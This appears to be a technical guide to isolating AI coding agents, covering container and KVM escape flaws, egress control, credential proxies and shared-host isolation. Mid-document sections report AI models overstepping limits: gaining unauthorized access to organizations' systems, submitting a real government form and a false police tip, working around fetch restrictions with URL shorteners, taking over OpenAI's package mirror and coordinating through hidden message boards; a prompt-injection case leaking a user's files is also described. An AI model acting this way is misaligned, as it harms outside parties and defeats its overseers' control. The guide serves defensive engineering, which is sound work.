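Code can escape some containers without exploiting a flaw. Docker runs a background service, normally as root, that accepts requests through a file called the Docker socket. Developers sometimes mount this socket inside a container so that an agent can build and start other containers. The agent can also have the service create a container with access to the host's files, so access to the socket amounts to control of the host.

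Privileged mode has a similar effect because it switches off most of a container's restrictions and exposes the host's devices. People use it to get difficult software working and then forget to turn it off.

The operator has to remove the socket or the setting, because security updates don't help when the software is doing what the operator told it to do. The operator can also have the system reject both in future. For Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends the built-in "restricted" standard, which refuses privileged containers and mounts of the host's folders. In AISI's container-breakout benchmark, models had far less success with difficult flaws than with bad settings, which supports fixing settings first.

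If an agent needs Docker, it is safer to give it its own Docker service inside a virtual machine. Docker (2026) did this in January, when it moved its sandboxes for coding agents to microVMs. The agent can build and run containers there without access to the host's Docker service.

### The record of flaws

Even correctly configured boundaries have failed. These are some of the better-documented cases since late 2025.

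| Flaw | Affected layer | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runC flaws, November 2025 | The program that sets up containers | Control over a container's mounts, for example through a Dockerfile | runC 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2026-23111, February 2026 | Host kernel: network packet filter | An ordinary account that can create user namespaces | Kernel update |
| KVM memory flaw, March 2026 | Host kernel: KVM | Control of a guest | Kernel update |
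| Copy Fail, April 2026 | Host kernel: cryptography sockets | Code in a default container | Kernel update; Docker Engine 29.4.3 blocks the route on most hosts |
| Januscape, July 2026 | Host kernel: KVM | Root in a guest, with nested virtualization on | Kernel update; until then, turn off nested virtualization |

The runC flaws let an attacker make runC give a container write access to files that control the host's kernel. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that this required a container with custom mounts. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image, can request such mounts. An agent that builds an unfamiliar project's Dockerfile therefore gives an attacker a way to exploit the flaws, even if the operator runs only trusted images. Two other container runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

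User namespaces helped against runC's flaws because they make root inside the container an ordinary account outside it, which can't write to the kernel's control files. But they also made CVE-2026-23111, a one-character mistake in the kernel's packet filter, easier to reach. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that researchers had published a working exploit, four months after the fix. The exploit gave an ordinary user root access and broke out of a container, and it relied on ordinary users being able to create namespaces. A sensible compromise is to start the container in a user namespace, remove its special privileges and stop the code inside from creating more namespaces.

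Copy Fail was worse because it let any ordinary user write four chosen bytes into the page cache of any file they could read (University of Toronto, *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, 2026). The host and its containers share one page cache, so a change made in one container could show up on the host and in every other container that used the same file.

The fix was slow to reach users. InfoQ (2026) reports that kernel developers merged it on April 1, the researchers went public on April 29, and the major Linux distributions began shipping updates only after that. According to Docker (2026), Ubuntu still had no kernel update on May 27, four weeks after the exploit became public. A related flaw, Dirty Frag, followed within about a week.

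To protect unpatched hosts, Docker first used seccomp to block the type of socket that the exploit needed. But an older system call can create the same socket and passes its details through a pointer, which seccomp can't follow. So Docker blocked that whole call, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Its next version used AppArmor and SELinux, two sets of access rules that the kernel checks when it creates the socket. Hosts with neither remained exposed through the older call until they got a new kernel.

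Copy Fail was one of many such flaws. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine for May to July 2026. Attack code was public for all nine, and attackers were already using two of them. In October, *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) described another, a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's virtual network switch that could make an ordinary user root. Some of these flaws can't be exploited from inside a container, because its seccomp filter may block the necessary system call or the host may not load the faulty part of the kernel, so an operator has to check each one.

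Researchers also reported ways to attack a host from inside a virtual machine this year. In March, Openwall (2026) published an Amazon researcher's report of a KVM flaw that let a guest crash its host or corrupt the host's memory. A later KVM flaw, Januscape, had gone unnoticed for about 16 years. KVM was reusing a record of the guest's memory without checking that it was the right kind, and the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes the fix as one extra check. The public attack code only crashes the host, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, used the flaw in Google's contest for breaking KVM and has an unreleased exploit that runs code on the host. In *Zapscape*, Kim describes another flaw in the same area of KVM that lets a guest run commands on the host as root.

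Firecracker's short list of devices doesn't protect against these flaws, because Firecracker runs on KVM. Operators can make Januscape much harder to exploit by turning off nested virtualization until the host has a fixed kernel, as Arnold (2026) advises in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*. Operators who run microVMs inside rented virtual machines can't do this, because their microVMs depend on nested virtualization. Arnold warns that one customer could compromise another on an unpatched cloud host that offers the feature.

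### Whether a container is a security boundary

A properly configured container stops most accidents and much ordinary malware, because they don't attack the kernel. Cohen and Fogel write that "Containers aren't security boundaries", because an escape through the shared kernel compromises the host, but taken literally this is too strong. A history of escapes doesn't settle the question either, since KVM has also had escapes and still counts as a boundary.

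A container lets untrusted code call the host's kernel directly, and Podala Narasimha points out that a single kernel flaw is then enough for the code to escape. A microVM exposes much less of the host.

In a default container, an attacker could use Copy Fail to change files that the host and other containers were using, but in a microVM the same attack would reach only the guest's own page cache. Srnka, in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, says that this kept E2B's Firecracker sandboxes safe. E2B sells microVM sandboxes, so Srnka has an interest in the conclusion, but it follows from how the two designs handle memory. Januscape requires root in the guest, so an attacker might have used Copy Fail first and then Januscape. That would have required two unpatched kernels and nested virtualization, whereas the attack from a container required only Copy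 Fail.

The flaw counts support the same conclusion, since only one of the nine entries in Wisconsin's tracker is in KVM. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the count partly reflects where researchers searched. Researchers now search with AI, which helped them find Copy Fail, and a capable agent inside a sandbox could look for flaws in the same way. Old estimates of how rarely containers fail are therefore less reliable.

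A container separates code from the host, but only weakly if the code attacks the kernel. A hardened container can still be enough. Podala Narasimha's example runs the code as an ordinary user, drops all Linux capabilities, keeps the default seccomp filter, makes the system files read-only and limits memory and CPU use. For code that an agent generates, Podala Narasimha treats these settings as an addition to gVisor or a virtual machine, which is the safer default.

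*CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a test of the Copy Fail exploit by an administrator of GNOME's build machines. The hardened set-up used rootless Podman, in which neither the container nor the software that manages it has root privileges on the host. The kernel blocked the exploit from becoming root. Rootless mode alone probably wouldn't have stopped the exploit from changing shared files, though, since that step needed no special privileges. The administrator had earlier cited the same flaw as a reason to give each job its own virtual machine.

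A hardened container is enough when an escape would do little damage. Everything on the host should belong to the same operator, the host should hold nothing valuable, and the operator should be able to update it or shut it down within days. Suppose wiping and rebuilding a machine after an escape costs $2,000, and one harmful run in a hundred escapes. The average loss from escapes is $20 per harmful run, which hardly justifies a stronger boundary. An easy way to meet these conditions is to run the container inside a virtual machine used for nothing else.

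### Choosing an option

The choice should start with what the code needs to run, since an agent that can't do its job will soon have a way around the sandbox. An operator can then pick the strongest isolation that meets those needs and is fast enough. For an agent that writes and tests ordinary Linux software, this is usually a microVM that starts from a snapshot. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, gives each job its own Firecracker machine for much the same reason. Operating-system rules suit short commands on a machine with no hostile tenants better, and a full virtual machine suits work that needs Windows or special hardware.

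| Option | Compatibility | Speed | Strength: what must fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Only programs compiled for it, which can't start other programs | Very quick to start | The runtime |
| Operating-system rules | Most command-line tools for the host's own system | About 5 ms to start with Sandlock; little slowdown | The rules or the host's kernel |
| Hardened container | Most Linux software; awkward if the code needs Docker | 44 ms for runC alone, about 260 ms for a Docker command | The settings, runC or the host's kernel |
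| gVisor | Most Linux software, with some gaps | About 160 ms to start; slower file access | The Sentry, then usually the host's kernel or the Gofer |
| MicroVM | Linux software, including Docker; no graphics cards with Firecracker | 40 to 70 ms from a snapshot, about 1 second from scratch | KVM, or the monitor and its jailer |
| Full virtual machine | Other operating systems and more hardware | Usually slower to start; more memory | KVM or the monitor, which has many more devices to attack |
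| Separate machine | Anything the hardware can run | Often minutes to prepare; no slowdown afterwards | A network service, a credential or a file that someone copies back |

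## Controlling network access and credentials

Isolation doesn't stop code from sending a key out through a connection that the operator allows. Two other controls limit this loss. Egress control restricts the network destinations that code may contact. A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests, so the code never holds them. Most operators need both, because the proxy protects only credentials. Source code and test data have to be inside the sandbox, and only egress control stops code from sending them out.

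### Building egress control

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test tries to install a newer version of a library. On an ordinary machine, the installer looks up the IP address for the package registry's name and connects to it. The operator wants to allow that connection and block all others.

The safest starting point is a sandbox with no network access, to which the operator adds exceptions. The rules have to be kept outside the sandbox so that code that gains root access inside can't change them. They also have to cover every protocol, since code can send data over any of them. Docker's microVM sandboxes are one example, according to *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT that draws on a post by Docker. Web traffic goes through a proxy on the host, and any other TCP connection needs a rule that names its address and port.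 The sandbox blocks UDP and ICMP.

Network rules have to survive a restart. According to *CVE-2026-12539* in the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, Docker applied its ICMP block only when it first created a sandbox's network. If the Docker service restarted and rebuilt the network from disk, the block disappeared, and the sandbox could send ICMP messages to any host.

The operator routes permitted traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), code in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to such a proxy. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list and prompts the user about any new one.

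When web traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy can see which domain the code connects to but not what the code sends there. An operator who wants to allow downloads but block uploads needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The programs in the sandbox must then trust a certificate issued by the operator.

DNS lookups need their own control because code can use them to send data out of the sandbox. A query usually ends up at a server run by the domain's owner, so code can send that owner data by putting it in the name it looks up. Until version 0.33.0, Docker's sandboxes applied the list of allowed domains to web traffic but forwarded every lookup to the host, according to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists all earlier versions back to 0.13.0 as affected. The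 simplest remedy is to have the proxy look up each name after approving it. If some programs must look up names themselves, the sandbox's name server should answer only for names on the list.

The last step is to block private addresses, which work only inside a local network. The proxy sits on the host or the company network, so it can often contact databases and administration pages that the sandbox can't. It should refuse all private addresses, the host's own address and the cloud metadata service, which is at 169.254.169.254 on the largest clouds. The proxy has to check the numerical address as well as the name, because the owner of an allowed domain can point it at a private address. It then has to connect to the address it checked without looking up the name again, since a second lookup could return a different address.

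With these controls in place, the installer sends its request for the registry to the proxy. The proxy checks that the name is on its allowlist, looks it up in DNS, confirms that the address is public and connects. If the new library is malicious and tries to reach a domain that isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the request, and no DNS query leaves the host.

### What each level of access allows

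| Access | What the agent can do | What bad code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Edit, build and test with software that is already installed | Damage the sandbox's files, or hide something in the patch |
| Package mirror | Also install and update packages | Bring in a malicious package, or attack the mirror and use its connections |
| Short allowlist | Also use a few named services, such as a code repository | Use any function of those services, including uploads |
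| Open access | Also read any website and call any public service | Send data anywhere, and act on strangers' systems |

An operator can connect the mirror while the agent installs packages and disconnect it before the tests, most of which need no network.

Data can leak even through a short allowlist. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only a few domains, including Anthropic's programming interface (API). In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key that belonged to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's domain was on the allowlist.

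Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gains root there might be able to interfere with the proxy, so a check like this is safer on the host where the design allows. Wherever the check runs, an allowlist entry should specify an account as well as a domain, since permission to push to one repository is much narrower than permission to contact GitHub.

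Open internet access puts other people's systems at risk as well as the operator's. In AISI's deliberately permissive hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

An operator can also provide open internet access by mistake. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected.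 Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for models unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier is a useful backup to a network rule.

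### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a broader set of unintended actions by Claude, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September.

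In one case described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. If the sandbox had allowed connections only to the practice copy, the model would have got an error message instead.

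Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions can omit harmful ones that its writer didn't foresee. A proxy that let the agent read pages but blocked form data would probably have stopped the tip, though some websites accept forms through the same kind of request that fetches a page.

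Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Keeping the operator's own credentials out of the sandbox would not have protected the data those tokens gave access to. An agent with open network access can find other people's credentials, which no operator can list in advance.

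Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure it had previously applied more narrowly. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, because a copied website never behaves quite like the original, but that seems acceptable for a test. A coding agent can usually do its job with a mirror and a few named services, so its operator can get most of the same protection without blocking all network access.

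### Services that pass on their own access

Transitive access is access that code gains through a service it is allowed to use. OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way in July 2026, when they took over their package mirror.

Code doesn't always have to take over a service to reach outside addresses, because some services fetch them on request. Claude's web-fetch tool does this, and Anthropic had limited it to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. The limit was meant to stop an attacker from telling the model to put private information in a web address and then visit it. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found that the tool could also visit addresses embedded in web pages, so an attacker's page could supply the addresses.

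Anthropic's October report describes a similar case involving URL shorteners. Anthropic had limited the length of the addresses that some fetch tools accepted, partly to block injection attacks. Several models used a free shortening service to turn a long address into a short one, then gave the tool the short address, which redirected to the long one. The models were trying to finish their tasks, and no attacker was involved.

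An operator who follows these chains to the end will find that the code can reach the entire internet through a mirror with unrestricted access, but only two package registries through a mirror limited to those two. Even then, anyone with an account can upload to public registries, so the mirror should send them only download requests.

The mirror therefore needs its own egress control, at least as strict as the sandbox's. The operator should turn off any feature that fetches arbitrary addresses and make the mirror refuse redirects to unlisted sites. Anthropic's extra proxy for Cowork similarly blocks request headers that would make its servers fetch something else. Each run should have its own read-only credential for the mirror, and the mirror should hold no keys to other systems.

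A stricter design removes the mirror's internet connection. A separate job downloads approved packages on a schedule and copies them to the mirror, so code that takes over the mirror still can't reach the internet through it. An agent that needs an unapproved package has to wait for the next download, which may be acceptable for a mature project but would be tiresome for a new one.

### Following a request through a credential proxy

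Once the test passes, the agent needs a credential to push its fix to the team's GitHub repository. Without a proxy, the operator would put a GitHub token in the sandbox, where any program could copy it. Claude Code's web version keeps the token outside the sandbox, and Anthropic describes how a push works in this setup.

The agent runs `git push` as usual, but Git connects to the proxy instead of GitHub and authenticates with a credential that has limited permissions. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, for example whether the push is to the branch assigned to this session. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. If malicious code tries to push to the main branch, the proxy blocks the push, even though the real token might have allowed it.

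For web requests, a proxy can replace a placeholder with the real credential. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) explains that when an agent in one of Docker's sandboxes calls a model provider, it sends a dummy value in place of the API key, and a service on the host substitutes the real key. Existing software works without changes because it can send the dummy value the same way it would send a real key.

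The operator also has to account for keys for the sandbox service itself. In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) told customers to replace API keys they had used with its default set-up, after a flaw exposed keys only in sandboxes where code could become root.

### What code can do with a key it cannot read

A credential proxy stops code from copying a key, but the code can still use the key through the proxy. If the key grants permission to delete a repository and the proxy doesn't block deletion requests, malicious code can delete the repository.

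Login keys for SSH, a protocol for connecting to other machines, have the same problem. Docker's sandboxes leave the developer's SSH key on the host and forward requests to a program there that signs in for the code. @IT notes that code in the sandbox can't copy the key but can use it for as long as the sandbox runs. The network rules limit where the code can use the key, because every SSH connection needs a rule for its address and port.

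The key behind a proxy therefore needs narrow permissions, a short lifetime and a fixed destination, since each limits a different kind of damage. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) illustrates the first two. It describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries. In the first round, automated scanners used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes, so setting the keys to expire after an hour would not have prevented their use.

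Thieves used the OpenAI keys differently, in small bursts at first. Several quiet weeks followed, until one key received 143 requests in under a day and lost its entire balance. A one-hour expiry would have prevented that. In the second round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. The keys were in public images, so a key stolen from a private sandbox might take longer to reach a buyer. Malware that sends keys straight to its author could be just as fast, though.

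Short-lived credentials help less when the damage happens quickly. Suppose a stolen key lets a thief spend $50 an hour. If the key lasts 90 days, the loss could reach $108,000 (2,160 hours × $50). If it lasts an hour, the loss is at most $50. But a thief can delete a database in seconds, so preventing that requires narrower permissions.

Temporary keys are not enough, as a flaw in Amazon's AgentCore, which runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, shows. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could run commands in the sandbox. They then read the temporary credentials of its execution role, the Amazon identity that a customer can attach to a sandbox. They did not break Firecracker's isolation, and the possible damage depended on the role's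 permissions. BeyondTrust got around Amazon's first fix, but version 1.18.1 of the software blocked that workaround.

The attack worked only if the customer had attached a role and let untrusted input reach the package installer. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need Amazon's services, and otherwise giving the role as few permissions as possible. It also warns that misuse could look like normal activity in Amazon's logs.

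### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A fixed destination matters because a proxy that sends a key to the wrong server exposes the key. Docker Sandboxes had this flaw, CVE-2026-136998, until Docker patched it on November 30, 2026. Peyton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, described it the same day in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

The flaw involved agent kits, which are packaged configurations for agents, often written by third parties. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the developer's key. On later runs, it checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not the domain. Someone who controlled the kit could publish an update that pointed to their own server, and the proxy would add the real key to the request and send it there without the developer's renewed approval.

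The key never entered the virtual machine, and nothing escaped from it. In SideKernel's terms, the north boundary failed even though the south boundary held. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the log didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked legitimate.

The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0. It involved 13 services that shared the faulty code. PCQuest lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test Anthropic key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread use of it. Endor Labs rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10. The company sells software security products, but Docker's patch confirms that the flaw was real.

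Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth credentials (tokens that a service issues after a user logs in). It also ignores approvals that name no destination, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. Users should upgrade, review the approvals they have given to kits and replace any key that a suspicious kit could have used. Docker's log isn't enough to rule out a theft, so the provider's billing and usage records are a better place to check for one.

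Together with the gaps in name lookups and ICMP, this makes at least three flaws in Docker's network controls in 2026. Exploiting them did not require an escape from the virtual machine. Similarly, Anthropic has found virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp dependable, but the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. An operator with limited time for security review should probably spend most of it on the proxy, and should have the proxy log each use of a credential and its destination.

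### Testing a database migration without the production password

Suppose a company asks an agent to write and test a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure, to prevent two customer accounts from sharing an email address. The quickest way to let the agent test the migration is to give it the production database password, but then any program in the sandbox can read or delete the real customer records.

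Instead, the operator sets up a job that runs outside the sandbox and that the agent can't edit. The job uses the production password to copy the database's structure, but not its contents, into a temporary database, then adds 10,000 invented customers. The temporary database has its own password, which the agent can safely hold without a credential proxy because it opens nothing else and stops working when the operator deletes the database an hour later.

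The sandbox's network rules allow connections to the package mirror and the temporary database. Because the database has a private address, the operator has to exempt that one address and port from the block on private addresses. If the agent finds the production database's address in a settings file and tries to connect, the connection fails. If a faulty migration deletes the customer table in the temporary database, the operator loses only 10,000 fictional customer records.

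The migration passes, but invented data often lacks the irregularities of real data. Suppose 37 pairs of real accounts share an email address, so the new rule would fail in production. To catch this, a second job restores last night's backup on an isolated machine with no outside network access and runs the migration there. That machine holds both real customer data and untrusted code, so the job returns only whether the migration succeeded, how long it took and how many accounts broke the rule. It shouldn't return the database's error messages, which often include the value that caused the problem, in this case a customer's email address. A hostile migration could still encode a little customer data in the numbers, so the operator should also limit how many times the agent can request this test.

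The agent learns of the 37 duplicates, adds a step to merge them and tests again on the temporary database, this time with some duplicates among the invented customers. After a person reviews the migration, a separate deployment system applies it to production with a credential the agent has never been able to use.

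## Hosts shared with other users, teams or runs

Ten teams that use coding agents could each have their own server or share one large one. The shared server is usually cheaper and easier to run, but in the earlier example, sharing raised each team's expected loss almost tenfold. How much isolation the runs need depends on who uses the server and what else they share.

### Matching the isolation to the co-tenants

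These are reasonable starting points, and they get stricter from top to bottom.

| Co-tenants | Kernel | Disk and caches | Credentials | Package mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's own runs | Shared | Shared read-only caches; a separate working copy for each run | Separate for each task | Shared |
| One team | Shared, with hardened containers | Shared read-only caches; separate working copies | Separate for each person | Shared, read-only |
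| Several teams | gVisor or a separate kernel | Shared caches for public software only | Never shared across teams | Shared for public packages; private ones separate |
| Paying strangers | Separate for each session | Separate | Never shared | One per customer, or none |
| Models tested for hacking ability | Separate for each run, on hosts used for nothing else | Separate, and wiped after each run | None of value | None; the operator installs packages beforehand |

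When all the runs belong to one user, they can share a kernel because an escape exposes only that user's data. They still need separate working copies, since one agent might delete a build folder while another is testing. They also need separate credentials if some tasks involve untrusted text. For example, if one agent summarizes public bug reports and another publishes releases, sharing credentials could let a prompt injection in a bug report give an attacker the publishing key.

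A team also has to control what each member can do through a shared agent. Such an agent often has its own account with broad permissions, so someone who isn't allowed to open a repository can ask the agent to open it. Podala Narasimha recommends that the agent present the user's identity along with its own, so that a request succeeds only if both have permission. With separate credentials, the team can also see whose run misused a key and revoke that key without stopping everyone's work.

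When several teams share a host, a plain container is no longer enough, because code that escapes it can expose data that the code's owner was never supposed to see. One mirror can serve public packages to all the teams, but private packages often contain a team's source code, so each team should need its own credential to download them.

A company that sells sandboxes to the public has to assume that some customers are attackers, who can choose their code and pay for as many attempts as they like. It also has to watch outgoing traffic, because code can harm outsiders without escaping the sandbox. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud service Modal had left open to the internet without a login. Modal confirmed that its isolation held, but the agents used the application to relay requests to other companies.

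Tests of hacking ability need the strictest isolation, since the operator has asked the model to find flaws and has often turned off its safeguards. Agents in separate runs of the same test also have the same goal, so what one discovers can help the next. In the July test in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access, the agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out. But one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Agents can exchange messages through any place that one can write to and another can read, so a shared website can undermine the isolation between virtual machines.

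### Less visible forms of sharing

When users take turns with the same sandbox, one user's code can affect the next user by leaving behind a modified package or a background process. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users lets one session contaminate another. A cleaning script removes only what its author thought of, so it is safer to delete the sandbox and create a new one from a clean image for the next user.

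Snapshots can copy secrets into many sandboxes. If an operator logs an agent in to GitHub and then saves a snapshot of the virtual machine's memory to avoid repeating the login, every machine restored from that snapshot has the same token. Deleting the token's file before taking the snapshot may not help, because copies can remain in memory or in unused parts of the disk. Restored machines can also start with their random-number generators in the same state, so two of them might create the same secret key. Recent Linux kernels can detect a restore and refresh their own generator, but a program that keeps its own generator may not do the same.

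If sessions share a snapshot, the operator should take it before any credential or user file enters the machine, and supply each session's credentials after restoring it. A snapshot of a paused session contains the user's data, so the operator should encrypt it, restore it only for that user and delete it when the session ends.

Shared caches are dangerous if one tenant can choose what another receives. Starting on July 9, agents in one of OpenAI's test runs got the company's package mirror to store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted container image. Any test machine that later requested the trusted name could have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Podala Narasimha's example configuration prevents this kind of substitution by requesting each image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A substituted image has a different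 digest, so the container software rejects it. A cache is also safer if only the operator's own jobs can add to it.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to divide than ordinary processors. Programs usually share one by taking turns, but this doesn't necessarily clear the data that each program leaves on the chip. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data that another had left in the GPU's local memory, including enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. A container with access to a GPU also calls the graphics driver in the host's kernel, which gives hostile code more to attack.

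Some NVIDIA data-center GPUs can be split into partitions with separate memory, which suits several teams in one company. For unrelated customers, it is safer to assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine and reset the GPU before the next customer uses it. This costs more, especially if a customer uses the GPU for only a few minutes an hour, but most coding agents don't need a GPU to run tests.

Processor timing can leak information between tenants even if they share no files. A processor can read its nearest cache in about a nanosecond, while main memory takes closer to a hundred. A program that times its own reads can sometimes tell which parts of the cache another tenant has just used, and that pattern can reveal parts of an encryption key. Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, made this more serious because programs could use it to read memory they weren't supposed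 to have access to.

A separate kernel doesn't stop these leaks, because the virtual machines still use the same processor. Many processors run two programs on each core at once, so the operator should turn that feature off or let only one tenant use a core at a time. The operator should also install processor updates and turn off memory deduplication, which stores identical data from different tenants only once. An especially valuable key should be on a separate machine. A single team, though, is much more likely to lose a secret by leaving a password in a settings file than through a timing attack.

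### One sandbox per session

Giving each session a new sandbox and deleting it afterwards prevents most leaks from one user to the next, but it adds a startup delay. According to Kubernetes (2026), a new pod, its basic unit for running containers, takes about a second to start. Users notice this delay when an idle agent has to resume.

Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project deals with this by preparing sandboxes in advance. An administrator writes a template that specifies the software image and settings. The template can also include network rules, according to Red Hat (2026), which offers its own build of the project. A "warm pool" keeps sandboxes made from that template running but unassigned. When a session starts, the agent's service submits a claim and receives one of them. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the claim hides the low-level details from the user. Claims can also improve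 security if users have permission to submit them but not to create pods, because those users can't choose weaker settings.

The pool's size depends on how quickly the system can replace the sandboxes it hands out. Suppose two sessions start every second at peak. If a replacement takes one second, about two are in preparation at any moment, so a small pool is enough. If each server first has to download a large image, as in the 17.4-second start that Sivaraman and colleagues measured, about 35 are in preparation.

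Agent Sandbox can also pause an idle sandbox and resume it when network traffic arrives. A sandbox can keep its files in persistent storage, which suits a developer who returns to the same task later, but a sandbox with saved files should not pass to another user. According to Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), the operator can set exactly when the system deletes a sandbox, so a forgotten session doesn't remain indefinitely.

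Agent Sandbox works with ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata Containers, so whether each session gets a separate kernel depends on which the administrator chooses. The example in Podala Narasimha's paper uses gVisor and puts the sandboxes in a namespace with no permissions on the cluster. It also turns off the cluster API token that Kubernetes normally gives each pod. These settings follow sensible principles, but the paper doesn't measure how well they stop attacks.

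Kubernetes also publishes a hardened template that uses gVisor and blocks all outbound traffic except DNS lookups. The operator still has to restrict the name server, because those lookups can carry data out. Agent Sandbox gives each sandbox a stable network name so that agents can find each other. This helps one user's agents work together, but the network rules should stop them from contacting another tenant's agents.

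### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The containers in OpenAI's July 2026 incident belonged to an internal service for training and testing models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the service provided a shell, Python and other tools, and controlled each container's network access separately. Depending on the task, a run might have no internet access or might read web pages through a central cache. Many runs used the same credential to access the package mirror, which ran JFrog Artifactory, a commercial package server.

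OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the breach. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes, and the mirror gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both activities at about that time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was.

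The second sign was an alert on June 27, a day after agents gained administrator access to the mirror. Staff investigated and let the run continue. The third sign was the mirror's failure on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had taken control of the mirror as an administrator, and they took it offline. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and built a new mirror. Rebuilding the mirror also erased the messages.

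Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, less than 48 hours after the new mirror came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. They also created a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Removing the shared credential didn't stop the communication because agents could create folders on the new mirror without logging in.

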